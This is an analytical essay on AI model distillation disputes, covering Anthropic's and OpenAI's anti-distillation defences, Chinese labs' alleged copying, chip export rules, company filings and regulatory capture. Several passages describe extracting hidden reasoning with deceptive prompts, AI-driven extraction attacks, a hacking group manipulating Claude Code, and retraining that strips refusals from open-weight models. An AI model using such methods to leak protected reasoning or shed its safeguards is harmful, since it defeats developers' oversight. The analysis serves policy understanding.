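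Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The providers' argument would not lead us to expect a lab that Anthropic accuses of large-scale copying to give up some capability for safety. However, Moonshot was also under threat of American sanctions at the time, and its motives deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

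The precaution didn't achieve much. Kimi's predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Most of its hacking skill seems to have come from something other than texts about hacking, presumably general ability in programming and reasoning. Anthropic similarly reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either.

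That finding makes a narrow block less attractive, because a provider that refuses only hacking questions may still pass on much of the ability to hack through ordinary programming answers. This is the best argument I know for restricting distillation of harmless-looking work. But the argument applies to anything that makes a model a better programmer, including the lab's own reinforcement learning, and it applies to careful copiers as much as to reckless ones.

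Once Moonshot had published Kimi's parameters, anyone with enough computing power could also train the missing material back in. Further training can likewise undo refusals and filters in any open-weight model, copied or not.

### What the defences have changed

In October 2026 Anthropic estimated that its new defences had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more exact claim that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. 许 adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

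The estimate covers only reasoning that Anthropic knows distillers obtained. It excludes Claude's final answers and the summaries of its reasoning, which any customer receives, even though training on summaries still made the student model described earlier good at programming. It also excludes transcripts that labs buy from others. Some extraction may have gone unnoticed, and the count will fall whether distillers give up or learn to hide. Anthropic calls the evidence early.

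The two ends of its range differ greatly. Suppose Alibaba collected 151 billion tokens of Claude's writing from May to July, the lowest assumption above, and all of it was reasoning. A 90% cut would leave 15 billion tokens for a similar campaign, three-quarters the size of the set that Olmo 3 used. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion, which is much less useful for general training but still plenty for a narrow skill.

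OpenAI has published a different measure, based on internal tests of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. O’Shei reported that these attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 新智元, the company used six AI models as attackers. The success rate fell 270-fold, but only for the attacks OpenAI tested. At 0.2%, a distiller who made a million attempts would still succeed 2,000 times, if OpenAI did not ban the accounts first.

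OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents these defences as a layered system for the whole industry to build on. Anthropic has likewise urged other developers to adopt defences, since distillers can otherwise move to the least protected provider, as when Zhipu switched from Fable to other models. This advice is sound if the aim is to slow the spread of dangerous skills. But refusing a rival also gives a lab a competitive advantage when other providers do the same, because the rival then has no good model to distil from and can't easily find a substitute.

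Nobody has yet shown that the defences slowed a rival. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, when the model was closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had been at its release. That is very weak evidence about whether the defences work, because Moonshot probably did much of the training before Anthropic introduced the main one at the end of August. Labs also keep the data they already have, so a student model can still learn from answers Claude wrote in June.

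Any delay will therefore show up late. The providers could make it easier to recognise by publishing a prediction now, for example that by mid-2027 the labs they accused will have fallen further behind in agentic programming than in mathematics, where those labs have many other sources to learn from.

### Keeping copying and chips apart

Restricted access to chips could also cause such a delay. On 19 November 2026, a new American rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Labs such as Moonshot had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

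The article's headline mentions both the chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation, but Moonshot's forecast is about chips. If the company's next big model arrives six months late, providers shouldn't credit the whole delay to their usage terms.

Restrictions on chips and on distillation also affect each other. Anthropic argues that a lab needs advanced chips to use what it extracts, so a shortage of chips limits distillation. Lambert sees distillation as a substitute for chips, because a lab that pays for Claude's answers is in effect renting Anthropic's computing power. Both can be true, since a lab that loses some of its chips may want to copy more but have less capacity to train on what it copies. Lambert expects chip restrictions to have much more effect, and thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop when access is so widespread.

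ByteDance may again be a useful comparison. It faces the chip rule too, but if it really doesn't distil its rivals, better defences against distillation should hardly affect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by the end of 2027 Moonshot has fallen five months further behind the frontier and ByteDance has fallen three. We might then attribute about three of Moonshot's five months to chips and two to the loss of copied data. The comparison would be crude, because the companies differ in size and may hold different stocks of chips, but it is better than looking at Moonshot alone.

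Timing may also help identify the cause. Any Chinese lab that trained a model mostly between September and mid-November had less access to Claude's reasoning but still had its rented chips. If models from those weeks turn out weaker than expected in the skills the labs used to copy, the defences are a more likely cause than a lack of chips, unless the labs had stored enough of Claude's earlier answers to train on.

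## What companies tell investors, lawmakers and courts

Outsiders can't read the logs behind distillation accusations, but they can compare what a provider tells different audiences. A company that wanted to hide a commercial motive might warn Congress about danger and tell investors about lost sales. It would also have to choose its words more carefully where lying carries a heavy penalty.

| Audience | What the company wants from it | Penalty for a false statement |
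|---|---|---|
| The public | Customers, recruits and a good reputation | Mostly embarrassment, though regulators can act against deceptive marketing |
| Investors, in a share-offering filing | Money | Lawsuits from people who bought the shares, and prison for deliberate lies |
| Lawmakers and officials | Favourable rules, or action against rivals | Deliberate lies can be a crime, but prosecutions are rare |
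| A court | To win the case | Perjury charges, and questions from an opponent who has seen the documents |

### Anthropic's share-offering filing

Anthropic registered its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, as a company must before selling shares to the American public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks.

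Companies have a legal reason to warn investors about every threat their lawyers can think of. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over an important misstatement or omission without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. A vaccine maker could warn that counterfeits might reduce its sales and still care about the patients who receive them. Similarly, a warning that copying could hurt Anthropic's business doesn't rule out a safety motive. A warning about danger to the public doesn't prove that motive, since the lawyers would include it for its effect on the business.

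Risk warnings are better evidence of facts. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Google's parent company for allegedly warning that security flaws might be found when it had already found one. Since then, companies have had good reason to tell investors when a threat is already real.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic addresses distillation in the filing, saying that third parties have tried to copy its models, and may keep trying, by means that include systematic API requests. The company names two commercial harms, that Claude could become less distinctive and that competitors could launch cheaper products. It also warns that copiers could reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safety controls, which it says raises national security concerns.

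Anthropic had already described both kinds of harm in public. In February it complained that competitors could use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than by developing them. In the same statement, quoted by CyberScoop, it said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". This counts against the crudest version of the pretext charge, in which Anthropic talks about safety in public and mentions commercial harm only to investors. It doesn't show which harm mattered more when Anthropic closed an account.

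The filing does give a financial reason for keeping out some Chinese customers. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns that if it fails to stop foreign state actors from misusing its technology, or even appears to fail, it could face regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business. In September 2025 Anthropic determined that a Chinese state-backed hacking group had manipulated Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded.

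Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in the same month, and later estimated that the ban had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. If it expected a scandal or an official penalty to cost more, the ban was partly a way to avoid a larger loss. That would make the lost revenue weaker evidence of a safety motive.

Zhou also reports that Anthropic told investors that its export compliance measures had not always been effective, that it had voluntarily disclosed breaches, and that third parties had got around its controls.

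Anthropic can lawfully turn away customers for safety's sake. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Anthropic's directors can cite that purpose to justify a large, deliberate loss of revenue, which directors of an ordinary company might struggle to justify to their shareholders, although the law doesn't specify how much profit Anthropic's directors should give up.

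Readers disagreed about how strongly the filing emphasises danger. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, since Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic adjusts its message to its audience, which makes it harder to tell whether it exaggerates its concern in public or hides some of it from investors.

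### Using AI to build the next model

Anthropic told investors that it depends on using AI to develop AI, a use it restricts for others. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. By his reading, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Nolan reported that the company also disclosed that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

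Anthropic had sounded more cautious in June. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on 5 June that the company wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors. Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with the hidden limit on frontier AI development. By October, in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it was telling investors that it would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

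A company can, without contradiction, think a race is dangerous, favour a joint slowdown and keep competing until the others agree to stop. In the meantime, though, Anthropic has full use of its best models for AI research and gives its customers less use of them.

The investor filing also shows how much that advantage may be worth. If automated research decides which companies survive, denying it to rivals has great commercial value, and slowing its spread also matters greatly for safety if it is as dangerous as Anthropic fears. Anyone who accepts both claims should expect a company with either motive to impose the limit on Fable 5, so the filing does not reveal which motive is behind it.

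On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the new passages. Anthropic said it may soon reach the threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. It based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models, and said that no existing model had reached the threshold.

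Anthropic also admitted that it had once been slow to notice a large acceleration in its own development, and that this could happen again. The lapse is serious, and it weakens Anthropic's case for exempting itself from the Fable 5 limit on the grounds that it is more careful than other developers. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the lapse, although leaving it out could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

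The amendment includes a limit Anthropic might accept for itself. The company doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, and it is considering a policy change to keep people in control. If human oversight makes AI-driven research safe enough for Anthropic, it could offer Fable 5's full help to other developers who accept the same oversight, but it hasn't announced such an offer.

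凤凰网 adds, sceptically, that a share-offering document is also promotional, so a warning about a model that can improve itself may be a sales pitch. Investors could well take it as one, but Anthropic's lawyers would have to defend the statement in court if it turned out to have no basis.

### What OpenAI and Google told the government

OpenAI sent its February 2026 memo on DeepSeek to the US House select committee on China. The company complained about free-riding and warned that safeguards often disappear when a developer copies capabilities through distillation, making misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry more likely, according to the Taipei Times. Like Anthropic, it cited both commercial and safety harms.

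OpenAI's memo is weaker evidence than a share-offering filing would be. The company was not under oath or cross-examined, and the committee that received the memo was set up to study competition with China, so it had little reason to defend DeepSeek.

Google seems to have said less to lawmakers about distillation, at least in public. Its clearest statement was in a threat report, where it described model extraction as mainly a risk to developers. A company trying to turn Congress against its rivals would probably make a stronger claim, and Google may have done so in private meetings.

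In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI plan, OpenAI and Google both asked for copyright rules that allow AI training. OpenAI argued that training on copyrighted material should count as fair use, and that America could otherwise lose the AI race to China. Eleven months later, OpenAI warned Congress about a company that it said had learned from its models without permission.

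OpenAI has cited competition with China to argue for looser limits on copying when it wanted to train on copyrighted work, and for tighter limits when others copied its models. OpenAI can reconcile these positions, because copyright and contract are separate areas of law, and copying a model could pose weapons risks that copying a novel does not. But because OpenAI has used the China argument to support whichever position it needed at the time, the argument is poor evidence of its motive.

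### Sanctions threats and the law so far

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese firms could face financial sanctions and be added to the Entity List, Stan reported. Financial sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and cut it off from banks that deal in dollars. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to the foreign organisations on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department maintains.

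Stan attributes the threats to the accusations of distillation, especially the one against Alibaba. So a provider's complaint about its competitors helped produce a threat of sanctions, which would be far more damaging than anything in its usage terms. Closing Alibaba's accounts cuts off its access to Claude, but sanctions could also cut it off from chips, banking and foreign customers, and Anthropic would bear almost none of the cost.

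The threats do not appear to have become law. The White House memorandum of April 2026 doesn't bind private companies, and the House committee's vote on a bill that month was only an early step. By early December, it seemed that Congress had not passed the bill and the government had not sanctioned anyone for distillation. The licensing rule that took effect on 19 November binds companies, but it restricts computing power, not copying.

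The government may not need a new law. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, already requires the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant thefts of American trade secrets if the thefts seriously threaten national security or the economy. The answers Anthropic sells to any paying customer probably don't count as secret, but the hidden reasoning that copiers extract from Claude with deceptive prompts is more likely to qualify.

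Blacklisting might not stop the copying either. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Anthropic accuses it of using Claude in the summer of 2026. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips but evidently did not stop the company's researchers from using American models.

### Elon Musk's admission about xAI

An American lab has also copied OpenAI's models. Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled them. Outsiders can't tell from that word which models xAI used, how much data it took or how much it gained. But he was under oath and the answer hurt his own company, so it is better evidence of copying than outsiders have for most of the Chinese campaigns.

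OpenAI acted on the admission only in the dispute over Cursor, where it settled for a stricter contract. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have sued xAI over distillation or asked the US government to punish it, and no US official seems to have threatened xAI with penalties for copying.

Whether this difference undermines the security argument depends on which danger the argument is about. If a copied model is dangerous because its developer neglects safeguards, xAI should have caused at least as much alarm as a Chinese lab. Its Grok model produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale around the start of 2026, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. If the danger is that copied capabilities reach the Chinese military, it makes sense to treat an American company differently. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation makes the same distinction.

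OpenAI's complaints also depended on who was copying. It warned Congress about the misuse of DeepSeek's models, but in the Cursor dispute it complained mainly of broken contracts. The argument that copied models lack safeguards applies to both companies, though OpenAI may think copying by an American company is less dangerous. OpenAI relied on that argument when its audience had the power to punish a foreign rival.

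### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it can keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes for their products. Sanctions on distillers could keep out competitors, and strict rules for open-weight models could hold back the main substitute for Claude and GPT.

David Sacks accused Anthropic of deliberately pursuing regulatory capture. Nathan Lambert's criticism in June 2026 was milder, because he allowed that the leaders of these companies may be sincere. But a rule that shuts out small developers harms competition whether its supporters fear an engineered pandemic or a loss of market share.

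Anthropic's defenders can point out that its views have hurt it politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its positions on regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company said the government might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also said it expected to keep speaking out. President Trump had mocked Dario Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel".

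Risk warnings are easy to make, but some of these harms are real. The Pentagon dispute has reached an appeals court. Zhou recounts that the export order in June kept every customer off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the government lifted it. Stanciuc adds that the filing mentions an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the possibility that the export controls will return. A company that had captured its regulators would presumably have avoided most of this.

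Anthropic's political troubles came from other disputes, though. On distillation, the administration largely took Anthropic's side and even threatened its Chinese competitors with sanctions. Anthropic's willingness to annoy the Pentagon is therefore little help in judging its distillation policy, which Washington already liked.

A stronger reply is that in 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but almost no start-ups. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would normally want a rule that was expensive for small companies. According to Zhou, Anthropic also warned investors that stricter regulation in the West could let competitors elsewhere move faster. That risk gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want those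 competitors restricted too, but the warning also shows that Anthropic expects safety rules to put it at some disadvantage.

Lobbying records are of limited help. Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports of their total lobbying spending and the subjects they lobbied on. OpenAI reported about $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic about $720,000, up from $280,000. Those sums predate the argument over Chinese distillation, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. Even the newest reports don't show what lobbyists argued or how much a company spent on each subject.

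Election spending shows more about which policies the companies want. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI, has taken money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. Industry leaders are therefore funding opposing sides on regulation. They disagree much less about distillation, so the charge of regulatory capture is more plausible there than for AI safety laws in general.

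### Who could see internal records

Messages that managers wrote before cutting off a customer would be better evidence of motive than any later statement. A rival that lost access could sue and demand those messages through discovery, the process in which each side can require relevant documents from the other. But American antitrust law seldom obliges a company to supply a competitor, so a judge might dismiss the case before discovery began. Many customers have also agreed to settle disputes through arbitration instead of going to court. If the case did proceed, the judge might seal documents that contain trade secrets.

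After Anthropic's share offering, its shareholders will also be able to sue over how directors balanced profit against the company's public purpose, as Delaware law allows for listed public benefit corporations. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, $2 million is a tiny fraction of the shares. Shareholders can also ask to inspect board minutes, which might record why the board accepted the loss of Chinese revenue but are unlikely to mention the closure of a start-up's account.

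A congressional committee can subpoena records without suing anyone and publish what it finds, but its members choose the questions. The committee that received OpenAI's memo has an obvious interest in DeepSeek and much less in whether OpenAI treats American start-ups fairly. The FTC can also order companies to hand over information. In 2024 it used that power to study Anthropic's and OpenAI's partnerships with large cloud companies, so it could presumably ask how they enforce their terms against rivals.

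Some outsiders already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed its Risk Report, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* says Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

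Neither company is known to have included customer enforcement in that scope. The evaluators specialise in what models can do and how well developers control them, and a company might see closing an account as a purely commercial matter. The evaluators could still test some of the claims used to justify enforcement. For example, METR could examine how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's own research without opening any customer files. The result would be directly relevant to the reason for Fable 5's limit.

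To study motive, evaluators would need Anthropic's internal files. They could take every account the company flagged for distillation in one month and read the reasons staff recorded at the time, along with any messages from the sales team. Anthropic could first remove customers' names to protect their privacy, as long as it marked which customers were competitors.
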